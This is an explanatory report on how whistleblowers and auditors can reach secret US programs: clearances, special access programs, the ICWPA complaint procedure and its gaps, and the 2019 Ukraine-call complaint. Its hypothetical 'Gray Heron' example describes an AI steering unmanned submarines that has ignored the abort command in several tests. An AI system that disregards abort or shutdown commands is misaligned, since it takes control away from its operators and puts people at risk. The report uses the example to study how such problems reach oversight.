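# Whistleblower and auditor channels into secret US government programs

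## What makes a government program secret, and who is allowed to check it?

The United States government runs some of its military and intelligence work in secret programs. Congress funds these programs, but most of its members do not hear of them, and neither do most federal employees or the public. Congress has two main lawful ways to learn of a problem inside such a program. A whistleblower, meaning a person who works there and reports the problem, can bring it to light, or an official auditor can find it while examining the program. Both ways depend on rules about who may know what, and these rules vary by the kind of secret program. They would apply to a classified program that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) as they do to one that builds aircraft.

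### Clearance, need to know and being read in

Information is classified when an authorized official decides to protect it because its release could damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out three levels of classification. An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. People with access may challenge a classification they think improper, but the ban is weak because only they are in a position to notice a breach.

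A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level, but it does not give access to every file at that level. Obama's executive order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which is a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information for a lawful government task. An engineer who works on submarines and holds a Top Secret clearance has no right to read Top Secret papers about satellites. This definition also affects oversight, because the branch under scrutiny decides who needs to know. Under the order, a congressional investigator cannot certify their own need to know.

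Agencies then divide the most sensitive material into compartments. A compartment is a division within a classification level, usually Top Secret, rather than a fourth level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes how this works in the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that the law counts as doing intelligence work, half of them inside the Department of Defense. Compartments and sub-compartments belong to a larger control system, such as the one for human intelligence. Someone may work in one compartment for years and know nothing about another in the same system.

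Entry to a restricted program requires a formal step that officials call being "read in". This step is separate from the clearance itself, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade outlet for people with clearances, so a person can lose access to a program and keep the clearance. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets the procedure for the military's most restricted work. Somebody who already has access must nominate the newcomer and argue that the newcomer needs the information and will contribute, and a designated official then decides. The newcomer must hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance, satisfy the vetting rules, accept that they may be given a random polygraph examination, and sign a further nondisclosure agreement. A person who only suspects that a program exists therefore cannot start the process.

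### Special access programs and their three kinds

A special access program is a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level requires. Six officials may create one: the secretaries of defense, energy, homeland security and state, the attorney general, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community and reports to the president. Their principal deputies may also create one, as may anyone else the president authorizes. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it. Obama told these officials to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and the number of people in each one reasonably small. Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs and manage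 them separately from the military's.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the minimum number of people necessary and requires each of them to contribute to the program's execution or oversight. On paper, then, overseeing a program is as good a reason for access as working on it. How many overseers actually get access depends a good deal on the kind of program.

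The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its details secret, such as the materials or techniques involved. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself secret, and nobody may confirm it to a person without access. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a military project to develop a nuclear rocket engine, as a past example. A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress after deciding that such reporting would harm national security.

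A few people in Congress still learn of waived programs. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the secretary to give the withheld information to the chairman and ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of each of the "defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of these lawmakers at eight. The current Department of Defense instruction adds the committees' staff directors and a designated security manager, and it gives the leaders of the intelligence committees the same access to waived programs within their own jurisdiction. Anyone else in Congress needs the approval of the secretary or the deputy secretary.

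### Who does the checking

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it, receives complaints, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. DeVine (2024) writes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* that an intelligence employee who wants to take a serious matter to Congress normally goes to an inspector general first. The Department of Defense, the CIA and other agencies each have their own. In 2010, Congress also established the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), an office above the separate agencies. The president appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent. The office is part of the Office of the DNI, and employees from any of the 18 agencies and offices can bring it a complaint.

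The Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the Comptroller General, is Congress's audit agency. Its staff examine how agencies spend money and whether programs do what they are supposed to do. Unlike inspectors general, they work outside the executive branch.

In Congress, the armed services committees write defense policy into law, the appropriations committees decide how much money each program gets, and the intelligence committees, one in each chamber, oversee the intelligence agencies. According to PolicyRisk's *Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, in response to CIA abuses that an earlier Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, had exposed.

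For the most sensitive intelligence matters, the executive branch may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairmen and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. This group is different from the eight lawmakers who hear about waived military programs. The Gang of Eight has no seats reserved for the armed services or appropriations committees, though its members may also serve on them.

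The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system rather than the programs themselves. President Obama gave its director access to special access programs for that purpose. For an extraordinarily sensitive program, the agency may admit only the director. Without staff, the director can judge whether the program needs its level of protection but could hardly carry out a technical review of the work.

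### Pushing information out and pulling it out

Information can leave a secret program through a whistleblower who reports it or an auditor who goes in to find it. Both routes need a person who knows about the program and a person with the clearance and access to hear about it, but what tends to be missing differs between them.

An engineer on a secret program who has seen the test results and understands them must be willing to speak and must find someone who is allowed to listen. Under the classification order, a colleague with the same clearance but no access to the program is an unauthorized recipient, and the Department of Defense requires members of Congress to meet access conditions as well. An employee who discloses classified information to the wrong person risks suspension without pay, dismissal or the loss of access to classified information. DeVine explains that the whistleblower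 laws protect intelligence employees and contractors only if they follow the prescribed procedures, which do not allow disclosing classified information to the press.

Auditors depend less on personal courage than whistleblowers do, since looking for problems is their job. GAO can supply staff who are eligible for access, and committees in Congress are waiting for its findings. But a legal right to see records is of little use to an auditor who has never heard of the program that holds them. The audit's readers need access too, so a finding about a waived program may have only a handful of lawful readers.

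An inspector general can receive a whistleblower's disclosure and then send investigators to find what it left out. This makes inspectors general more useful than an office that only receives disclosures, provided that their staff can get access to the program.

### One program, 40 people

Gray Heron is a hypothetical program in which the Department of Defense and a single contractor are building an AI system to steer unmanned submarines. Forty people have access. Most are the contractor's engineers, and the rest are department officers and officials who manage or approve the work. In several tests, the system has ignored the command to abort a mission. The program is unacknowledged, and the secretary of defense has not designated it as intelligence-related. The table shows which overseers would know that the program exists under the ordinary rules and after a waiver.

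| Overseer | Unacknowledged | Unacknowledged and waived |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services and appropriations committees | Yes: all members may have access | Only the chairmen, ranking members, staff directors and a security manager |
| Intelligence committees | No | No |
| Gang of Eight | Not as a group | Not as a group |
| Department of Defense inspector general | Only if staff have access or an insider tells them | Only if staff have access or an insider tells them |
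| ICIG | No: the program is outside the intelligence community | No: the program is outside the intelligence community |
| GAO | Only if staff have access for a specific project | Only if staff have access for a specific project |

The waiver changes only one row, but that row covers most of the people in Congress who could have known about the program. It also affects GAO indirectly. Under the Department of Defense instruction, GAO staff get access to special access programs project by project. The department consults the leaders of the defense committees before granting access, unless existing legislation has already given GAO the task. In practice, GAO would probably audit Gray Heron only if one of the few lawmakers who already knew of it asked.

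The instruction lets the Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate leaders each nominate one aide for access to all of the department's special access programs. Read literally, that includes waived programs, but another paragraph limits those to the committee leaders and a few committee staff. It is therefore unclear whether these four aides would know about Gray Heron.

A chairman may have read a description of Gray Heron and seen its budget without learning about a particular series of tests or the abort command. Some of the 40 know about the command, and the chairman has the access to hear it from them. But most of them work for the contractor, and the Department of Defense bars contractor employees from giving program material to Congress unless the director of its central office for special access programs approves.

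If the CIA ran Gray Heron instead, a different set of overseers would know about it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2022 requires the head of an intelligence agency to notify Congress before establishing a controlled access program. It also requires regular reports to the intelligence and appropriations committees and has the DNI give briefings on each program at least twice a year. The overseers would include the CIA's inspector general and the ICIG, but not the armed services committees. An engineer who had watched the abort command fail could use the complaint procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA), which Congress wrote for intelligence employees and contractors.

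## How can an intelligence employee lawfully take a complaint to Congress?

An intelligence employee who wants to report a serious problem to Congress can submit a written complaint to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Congress created this procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA) of 1998, during a dispute with the president over who controls classified information. That dispute shaped the procedure but was not settled by the act.

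### Why intelligence staff needed their own procedure

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report wrongdoing, but Congress left the intelligence community out of it. According to DeVine, it covers only employees outside that community who work in an unclassified environment.

In the 1990s, an intelligence officer with something to report could ask managers for permission to tell Congress, or approach the intelligence committees without it. Few officers were willing to do either, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). Committee members and staff had asked junior and mid-level officers, and psychologists who worked with them, what kept people silent. The officers feared punishment for reporting and disliked "breaking ranks" by taking a problem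 outside their agency. They wanted a recognized channel inside the agency that would keep secrets safe and protect officers from both official punishment and quiet damage to their careers.

Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, built his bill on the inspectors general for this reason. They already worked inside the agencies, and existing law required them to report especially serious problems to Congress through the agency head. The bill extended that arrangement to problems employees reported. It gave employees a procedure but little protection from punishment. Later laws and presidential orders added that protection.

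### Who controls classified disclosures to Congress?

Until the mid-1990s, the agencies and the committees had an informal understanding that managers might discourage staff from approaching the committees but, as far as the House committee knew, would not punish those who did. That understanding began to break down in November 1996, when the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding, issued a memorandum on the subject. OLC was responding to a panel reviewing the case of a State Department official accused of making unauthorized disclosures to a member of the House intelligence committee.

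OLC argued that the president's roles as commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the country's sole representative in foreign relations require "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over the executive branch's national security information. It concluded that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to disclose such information to one of its members without official authorization. Randolph Moss of the Justice Department defended this position before the House committee in 1998. He argued that because the Constitution places executive power in the president, the decision to disclose a secret belongs to somebody who acts on the president's authority and answers to the president. An employee with a personal right to disclose, in his view, would bypass that line of responsibility.

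Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service disputed the claims about national security and control of employees. He argued from the debates at the Constitutional Convention that the commander-in-chief clause gave the president independent power only to repel sudden attacks. Congress had often used ordinary legislation to control how presidents handled military affairs. On control of employees, Fisher argued that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed extends to laws that keep the president out of certain decisions. If he was right, Congress could pass a law allowing an official to speak to a committee, and the president would have to respect it.

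The committee agreed with Fisher. It also pointed to the CIA's nondisclosure agreement, under which employees remained free to report unlawful or improper activities directly to the intelligence committees if they followed the rules for secure handling. The agreement is good evidence that the CIA had tolerated direct contact, but it does little to answer OLC's constitutional point, because the CIA wrote it and a president could have ordered the agency to change it.

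The committee found the administration's practical objections more compelling and accepted that the procedure had to allow for them. Robert McNamara, the CIA's general counsel, noted that the president may tell only a few congressional leaders about a sensitive covert action, and that a whistleblower might reveal it to the other members of a committee and their staff. A report about an officer whom the FBI suspected of spying could alert the suspect. A State Department lawyer recalled Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China, which a leak might have wrecked.

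The Senate passed a provision directing the president to tell all executive branch employees that they could lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing to an appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives in Congress. The administration called the provision unconstitutional and threatened a veto, and negotiators replaced it with a nonbinding statement. In March 1998, the Senate passed a modified version by 93 votes to one, and the administration again threatened a veto.

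Goss's bill avoided a direct conflict by routing the employee's complaint through the inspector general to the agency head, so that a senior official who answers to the president would send the secrets to Congress. Moss testified that the bill was constitutional as introduced, when it still contained a "holdback" clause recognizing that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances. Administration witnesses considered the clause constitutionally necessary, while other witnesses thought it surrendered a power of Congress. Goss removed it. He expected agency heads worried about an extremely sensitive disclosure to talk to the committee, as they already did.

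The committee's version of the bill also declared that Congress has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, and that no law requires employees to get permission before they tell the intelligence committees about it. The first finding, which DeVine quotes from the final text of the act, uses a term from the classification system to assert Congress's claim to this information, although executive branch officials otherwise decide who needs to know. But a finding records what Congress believes, and it cannot decide a constitutional question for the president or the courts. The House committee had observed in 1980 that the courts had never definitively resolved this question.

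The ICWPA therefore requires agency heads to forward complaints and gives them no power to refuse, but a president who accepts OLC's view may still tell an agency head to hold one back. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence knew that its model, the 1978 law that created the inspectors general, had the same weakness. A Senate committee wrote at the time that agency heads should pass on inspectors general's reports unaltered, but it deliberately left presidents able to claim privilege, a constitutional right to withhold information. It expected an agency head who deleted something to tell Congress what was missing and why.

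### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure is for an "urgent concern", which the law defines in three parts:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operations of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and more than a difference of opinion about public policy;
- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from it, on an important fact about an intelligence activity;
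- a reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

A problem that has gone on for years qualifies as "urgent" if it is serious enough, because the definition does not require an immediate danger.

Suppose again that the CIA runs Gray Heron, the hypothetical submarine program. An engineer who has watched the system fail to respond to the abort command can report a serious deficiency in the program's operations, while a colleague who thinks the CIA should not build unmanned submarines at all has a difference of opinion about policy. The distinction is harder to draw if senior officials know about the failures and have decided the risk is acceptable. The engineer would call this a serious deficiency, the officials would call it a policy judgment, and the statutes contain no test for deciding which it is.

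The rule on false statements avoids that difficulty. If the CIA had told the intelligence committees that the abort command worked in every test, the engineer could report the false statement without showing that the officials had misjudged the risk.

### Three statutes and several inspectors general

Congress set out the procedure in three statutes. The broadest, *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (5 U.S.C. 416), assigns employees of different agencies to different inspectors general. *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (50 U.S.C. 3033) governs the ICIG, and *Inspector General for Agency* (50 U.S.C. 3517) governs the CIA's inspector general.

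| Who is complaining | Inspector general | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor anywhere in the intelligence community | ICIG | 50 U.S.C. 3033 and 5 U.S.C. 416 |
| CIA employee or contractor | CIA inspector general | 50 U.S.C. 3517 |
| Employee or contractor of the Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office or National Security Agency (NSA) | Department of Defense inspector general, or the agency's own inspector general acting for that office | 5 U.S.C. 416 |
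| FBI employee or contractor | Justice Department inspector general | 5 U.S.C. 416 |

Because the ICIG accepts complaints from the whole intelligence community, most employees can choose between it and their own agency's inspector general. The choice determines who must forward the complaint. If the Gray Heron engineer goes to the CIA's inspector general, the complaint passes to the CIA director. If the engineer goes to the ICIG, it passes to the DNI. An engineer whose complaint is about the CIA director has good reason to prefer the ICIG.

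The law has a partial remedy for employees who choose an inspector general whose agency head has a conflict of interest. An agency head who decides that a complaint creates such a conflict must return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI instead. If the agency belongs to the Department of Defense, the secretary of defense receives it too. But agency heads judge their own conflicts, and the rule provides no other recipient when the DNI has the conflict.

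DeVine notes that the ICWPA makes no provision for members of the armed forces who work in intelligence agencies. A separate military law, 10 U.S.C. 1034, lets them communicate with any member of Congress or an inspector general, but it sets out no procedure for doing so without exposing classified information.

### From the complaint to the committees

The employee first submits a written complaint to an inspector general, who must give reasonable help with this. If a written submission is not feasible, the inspector general must write down what the employee says and treat that record as the complaint. An NSA employee may submit the complaint to the NSA's own inspector general, who has seven days to pass it to the inspector general of the Department of Defense.

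The employee must also confirm to the inspector general that they intend to report the matter to Congress. The 14-day period starts the day they confirm this. The committee's 1998 bill would have allowed 60 days.

Within the 14 days, the inspector general decides whether the complaint "appears credible", a lower standard than proof. Fourteen days would rarely be enough to fully investigate a secret program. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence intended inspectors general to have only a limited ability to judge the allegations as the employee reported them. An inspector general who receives the Gray Heron complaint might check that the engineer worked on the program and that the tests took place, and could leave others to determine the cause of the failures.

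The inspector general then sends the complaint and the credibility decision to the agency head. Under the original act, only credible complaints went forward. Congress changed this in 2001, and inspectors general must now send the complaint whether or not they find it credible. The agency head has seven days to forward this material to the intelligence committees and may add comments. Read literally, these rules mean the committees should also receive complaints that the inspector general did not find credible. DeVine describes the inspector general's duty more narrowly, as reporting credible complaints, so officials may not all read the text this way.

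The inspector general must tell the employee about each of these actions within three days.

Suppose the Gray Heron engineer gives the ICIG a written complaint on Monday, March 1, 2027, but does not mention Congress. On Wednesday, March 10, after talking with the ICIG's staff, she confirms that she wants the intelligence committees to have it. If March 10 counts as the first day, the ICIG has until Tuesday, March 23 to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The ICIG decides on March 23 that it does and sends it to the DNI that day. The DNI must forward it to the committees by Tuesday, March 30, and the engineer should hear by Friday, April 2 that this has happened.

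The committees would then have the complaint 20 days after she confirmed her intention and 29 days after she first wrote it down. These are calendar days, so weekends count. If she had confirmed her intention on March 1, the DNI's deadline would have been March 21. An employee who wants Congress to hear quickly should therefore say so at the start.

### Taking the complaint to the committees directly

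If an inspector general decides that a complaint does not appear credible, or sends the agency head an inaccurate version of it, the U.S. Code allows the employee to contact one or both intelligence committees directly. The employee must first give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then obtain, through the inspector general, the agency head's directions on how to make contact securely (the security guidance) and follow them.

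This requirement makes sense because the Gray Heron engineer may not know which committee staff have access to the program, where she can safely speak to them or how to get a classified document to them. But the law sets no deadline for the agency head to complete this task, although it sets deadlines for the inspector general's and agency head's other tasks.

In the example, suppose instead that the ICIG does not find the complaint credible and tells the engineer so on Friday, March 26. On Monday, March 29, she gives notice that she intends to contact the committees herself. If the DNI provides security guidance the next day, she could speak to committee staff that week. But if the DNI has provided none by the end of June, she still cannot lawfully contact the committees directly, and the DNI has missed no deadline. An employee's complaint in 2025 tested this gap.

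This gap fits poorly with what the House committee wanted. The committee described the employee's right to reject the inspector general's judgment and go to Congress as a check on the inspector general. It also intended the employee alone to judge whether the complaint had been forwarded accurately, and it thought employees could get the guidance anonymously. Goss had removed the holdback clause so that the law would not recognize any power to block a disclosure. But an agency head with no deadline for giving security guidance can delay a disclosure, which may be just as useful to an official who wants to keep a complaint from Congress.

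The direct route has a second gap because it depends on what the inspector general does. If the inspector general finds a complaint credible and sends an accurate copy to the agency head, who then fails to forward it, the wording of the law gives the employee no right to contact the committees. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence seems to have intended a broader right, since it described the route as available whenever a complaint did not reach Congress. This gap affected a 2019 complaint that the ICIG had found credible but the acting DNI held back.

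In 2022, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed reducing the agency head's role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022), the committee's bill would have let whistleblowers go directly to the leaders or designated staff of the relevant committees, whether or not an inspector general had found an urgent concern. Security officers in the inspectors general's offices would have provided confidential guidance. The House bill had no equivalent, and under the current text of 5 U.S.C. 416, the employee must still go to the agency head.

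### Telling the committees that a complaint exists

An employee who has submitted a complaint may also tell any member or staff member of the intelligence committees that they submitted it to a particular inspector general, and on what date. This right does not depend on the agency head, but it does not allow the employee to reveal what the complaint is about.

The notice can still be useful. A committee that knows of a complaint can ask the inspector general what happened to it, and an agency head will find it harder to let the matter drop quietly. The Gray Heron engineer could call a committee staff member on March 1, as soon as she had submitted her complaint. But the staff member could not work out from that date when the committees should receive the complaint, because the 14 days run from the engineer's confirmation on March 10. The law mentions only the fact and date of the submission,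 so the engineer could not be sure she was allowed to share the later date too.

The committees' interest matters more because the employee cannot go to court. The U.S. Code bars judicial review of any action that an inspector general or agency head takes under the procedure, so a judge cannot overturn a finding that a complaint is not credible or rewrite the security guidance. The bar refers to "an action taken", so a lawyer might argue that it does not cover a failure to act, but 5 U.S.C. 416 gives the employee no right to sue over such a failure. In practice, Congress has to enforce the procedure by demanding answers, holding hearings or using its control of the agencies' budgets.

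### How Congress has changed the law

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 created the ICIG and limited urgent concerns for that office to intelligence activities within the DNI's responsibility and authority. In 2019, OLC relied partly on that limit when it advised that a complaint about the president was not an urgent concern.

Congress responded in the act for fiscal year 2022 by giving the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether it is an urgent concern. An agency head who disagrees can say so in the comments to the committees but can no longer replace the inspector general's decision with their own or with OLC's. The amendment does not settle the older constitutional dispute. DeVine points out that presidents have claimed authority to limit disclosures of classified or sensitive information to Congress,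 and a president could make that claim about a complaint that everyone accepts is an urgent concern.

The act for fiscal year 2023 widened the definition. A complaint no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG no longer has to concern something under the DNI's authority. DeVine interprets the change as letting the ICIG accept complaints about activities that matter to national security generally. That interpretation may be too broad, because the amended definition still requires the problem to concern an intelligence activity. A complaint about a purely military program would probably still not qualify.

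These last two changes appear only in a note below the main text of 5 U.S.C. 416, and the note refers to another provision for how they apply. On December 27, 2022, four days after the wider definition became law, Congress reorganized this part of the code and restated the section as it had stood in October 2021. The main text therefore still describes an urgent concern as one "involving classified information" and omits the inspector general's sole authority. DeVine treats the wider definition as current law in all three statutes, but an employee who read only the main text could wrongly conclude that an unclassified problem did not qualify.

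Congress most recently changed the procedure in December 2024, in the legislation for fiscal year 2025. It required complaints to be in writing and changed the start of the 14-day period from when the inspector general receives the complaint to when the employee confirms that it is meant for Congress. The new rule lets inspectors general separate these complaints from the many that are not meant for Congress, but the period never begins for employees who do not know that they must confirm their intention.

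The same legislation opened the procedure to former employees and contractors, if the complaint arises from their time in the job. It also covers whistleblowers who come across evidence from a program that need-to-know rules bar them from knowing about. An employee who gives such evidence to an intelligence inspector general under the proper security procedures now makes an authorized disclosure, even without the required clearance or access, and so does not break a nondisclosure agreement or the laws against unauthorized disclosure. The employee must still store and handle the material correctly. An engineer who took a classified test report home before giving it to the inspector general could be in trouble for taking it home.

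These rules were still in place in the autumn of 2026. The U.S. Code as of September 22, 2026 lists no amendment to 5 U.S.C. 416 after December 2024, and a 2026 version of the Code's CIA provision lists none either. The intelligence authorization legislation for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 had therefore not changed either text by those dates.

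## Why was the 2019 complaint withheld from Congress, and how did it get there?

In August 2019, an intelligence employee used the ICWPA procedure to file a complaint about President Donald Trump. Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, did not forward it to the intelligence committees. OLC had advised him that the law did not require him to, and his office believed he could not release possibly privileged White House communications on his own authority. The House committee received the complaint 23 days after the legal deadline. By then the ICIG had revealed that the complaint existed, the committee had issued a subpoena, the press had reported its subject, and Trump had agreed to its release.

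| Date in 2019 | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | The employee submits the complaint to the ICIG | 0 |
| August 26 | The ICIG finds it credible and sends it to Maguire | 14 |
| September 2 | Maguire's deadline for forwarding it | 21 |
| September 3 | OLC advises in writing that he need not forward it | 22 |
| September 9 | The ICIG tells the House committee that a complaint exists | 28 |
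| September 13 | The House committee issues a subpoena | 32 |
| September 18 | The *Washington Post* reports that the complaint involves Trump and a foreign leader | 37 |
| September 25 | The House committee receives the complaint | 44 |
| September 26 | The committee publishes it, and Maguire testifies | 45 |

### The complaint and the ICIG's finding

On July 25, 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. The employee did not hear the call but learned about it from White House officials. In a letter to the chairmen of both intelligence committees, the employee alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to help him win reelection in 2020. In a classified appendix, the employee added that White House budget officials had told other agencies, around the time of the call, that Trump had ordered a halt to all security assistance to Ukraine. The employee thought the halt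 and the call might be connected. The employee also reported that White House lawyers had restricted access to the record of the call by placing it on a separate computer system meant for highly classified intelligence.

At the time, the 14-day period began when the ICIG received a complaint. Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, used all 14 days. He explained his decision in an August 26 letter to Maguire (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). His staff confirmed that the complainant worked in the intelligence community, had authorized access to the sources cited, and knew the subject. They also found other information that supported the allegation about the call. Atkinson noted signs of "an arguable political bias" in favor of a rival candidate but still found that the complaint appeared credible.

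He made that finding without asking for the record of the call, because he expected long negotiations over access and doubted he could get the record before the 14 days ran out. However, he sent the White House counsel a request for the records and a notice to preserve them on the same day he wrote to Maguire. The White House therefore knew by August 26 at the latest that the ICIG was interested in the call.

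McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three Republican leaders in the House, later challenged Atkinson over the evidence, writing that the allegations rested on such things as press reports and speculation. The law required him, as ICIG, to decide only whether the complaint "appears credible" and did not require first-hand knowledge. Their objection would be serious if he had to prove the complaint. The rough transcript of the call also confirmed an important part of the complaint. PBS reported that it showed Trump prodding Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a Democratic rival.

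### Why Maguire held it back

Maguire had been acting DNI for a couple of weeks when the complaint reached him. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he testified that he consulted the Justice Department and the White House. He said he could not hand over the complaint until they had settled whether executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold information, covered any of it. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he said nobody had directed him to withhold the complaint. Johnson (2019) noted in *Democrats Try to Seize on What Joseph Maguire Wouldn't Say* that Maguire would not say whether he had discussed it with Trump.

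The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) gave its reasons in a letter to the committees on September 13. Jason Klitenic, its general counsel, wrote that the complaint was not an urgent concern, so Maguire had no duty to forward it. Maguire could still have forwarded it voluntarily. Atkinson had pointed out that earlier DNIs sent complaints to the committees even when the ICIG had decided they were not urgent concerns. Klitenic replied that this complaint was different because it involved confidential and potentially privileged communications by people outside the intelligence community. He wrote that the DNI "lacks unilateral authority" to release those communications.

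OLC's advice therefore explains only part of the delay, because it relieved Maguire of the duty to send the complaint but did not forbid him to send it. The remaining obstacle was the possible privilege, which belonged to the president, the subject of the complaint. According to the transcript of the September 26 hearing, *Whistleblower Disclosure* (2019), Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked why Maguire had let the subject of the complaint help decide whether Congress would see it. Schiff also objected to Maguire's seeking advice from the Justice Department, because the complaint implicated its head, Attorney General William Barr.

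Klitenic also returned to the constitutional argument of the 1990s. He quoted the statement President Clinton issued on signing the ICWPA, which said that the Constitution lets the president control the disclosure of information when his duties require it. He also quoted a 2010 letter in which the Obama administration called it unconstitutional to give intelligence employees "unilateral discretion" to disclose classified information to Congress. Two earlier Democratic administrations had thus kept open the option that Maguire's office now claimed.

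The employee could not bypass Maguire either. Klitenic wrote that an employee could approach the committees directly only about a complaint that met the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson read the law differently, noting in his letter to Maguire that if he had rejected the complaint, Maguire would still have had to forward it within seven days, and the employee could have gone to the committees after getting security guidance. On Atkinson's reading, the employee would have had a stronger right to speak to Congress if Atkinson had not believed the complaint.

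### From the ICIG's notice to the release

A week after Maguire's deadline, Atkinson wrote to the leaders of the House committee that he had received a credible urgent concern and that Maguire had not forwarded it (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He said he believed Maguire was acting in good faith but that the handling of the complaint did not match past practice. He did not reveal what the complaint was about.

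The next day, Schiff (2019) demanded the complaint, which he said had been due by September 2. He argued that the law gave the DNI no discretion to withhold it. When Maguire's office refused on September 13, Schiff issued a subpoena that evening. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) answered on September 17 that it could not finish consulting other officials in less than two business days. Klitenic also declined to send Maguire to a hearing that week but offered to keep looking for an arrangement that would satisfy the committee.

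On the same day, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) told the committee that he and Maguire had reached an "impasse". Atkinson relied on a separate part of the law, which requires the ICIG to report to the intelligence committees any unresolved disagreement with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties. He disagreed with the Justice Department's view but considered himself bound by the decision Maguire had made after consulting it. He had asked Maguire to let him tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint, but Maguire had not agreed.

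The *Washington Post* reported the following evening, September 18, that the complaint involved Trump's communications with a foreign leader (cited in Coogle 2020, *Interfering with the Watchman*). Schiff (2019) confirmed in a letter the same day that Maguire would testify in public on September 26 and that the committee had therefore not subpoenaed his testimony. Schiff released Atkinson's letters to the committee on September 19.

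On September 24, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced a formal impeachment inquiry, and the complainant's lawyer notified Maguire that his client intended to contact the committees directly. The White House released the rough transcript on September 25, and the complaint reached the House committee late that day. The committee published a redacted version the next morning, shortly before Maguire testified.

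The process took 44 days, although the law allowed only 21. Atkinson met his 14-day deadline, and the entire delay came during Maguire's stage, which lasted 30 days instead of seven.

### Was the call an "urgent concern"?

OLC set out its reasoning in a memorandum dated September 3, a day after the deadline had passed. It later published an unclassified version, the Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). The argument has four premises:

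1. The DNI must forward a complaint only if it presents an urgent concern.
2. Under the law as it then stood, a problem counts as an urgent concern only if it has to do with the "funding, administration, or operation" of an intelligence activity that the DNI is responsible for.
3. Intelligence activities are the activities that the intelligence community carries out under the DNI's supervision.
4. The president is not part of the intelligence community, and his diplomatic call with a foreign leader was not one of its activities.

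OLC concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. It advised that a credible allegation of a crime by someone outside the intelligence community should go to the Justice Department instead. The department's Criminal Division had already received this one. Representative Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, said at the hearing that the department had decided to take no action.

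OLC based its definition of an intelligence activity on how Congress had used the phrase in other national security laws and on a presidential order that defines it as work the intelligence community is authorized to do. It also pointed out that Congress had described the problem in the ICWPA itself as wrongdoing "within the Intelligence Community". OLC described the ICIG's job as "to watch the watchers". He could examine how well the DNI guarded against foreign interference in elections, but not investigate the interference itself. OLC cited two federal appeals court decisions that drew a similar line for other inspectors general, who may check how an agency carries out its investigations but may not take them over.

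Atkinson argued that dealing with foreign interference in elections was part of the DNI's job. An executive order Trump signed in 2018 required the DNI to assess such interference after every federal election. Six days before the call, Dan Coats, then the DNI, had announced a new post to coordinate the intelligence community's work on election threats. Atkinson added that an official who sought foreign help in an election might break campaign finance law and would be exposed to pressure from any foreign intelligence service that knew about it.

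These points show that the complaint's subject mattered to the DNI, but OLC has the better reading of the definition. The definition required a problem relating to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and Atkinson did not clearly say which activity the call had affected or how.

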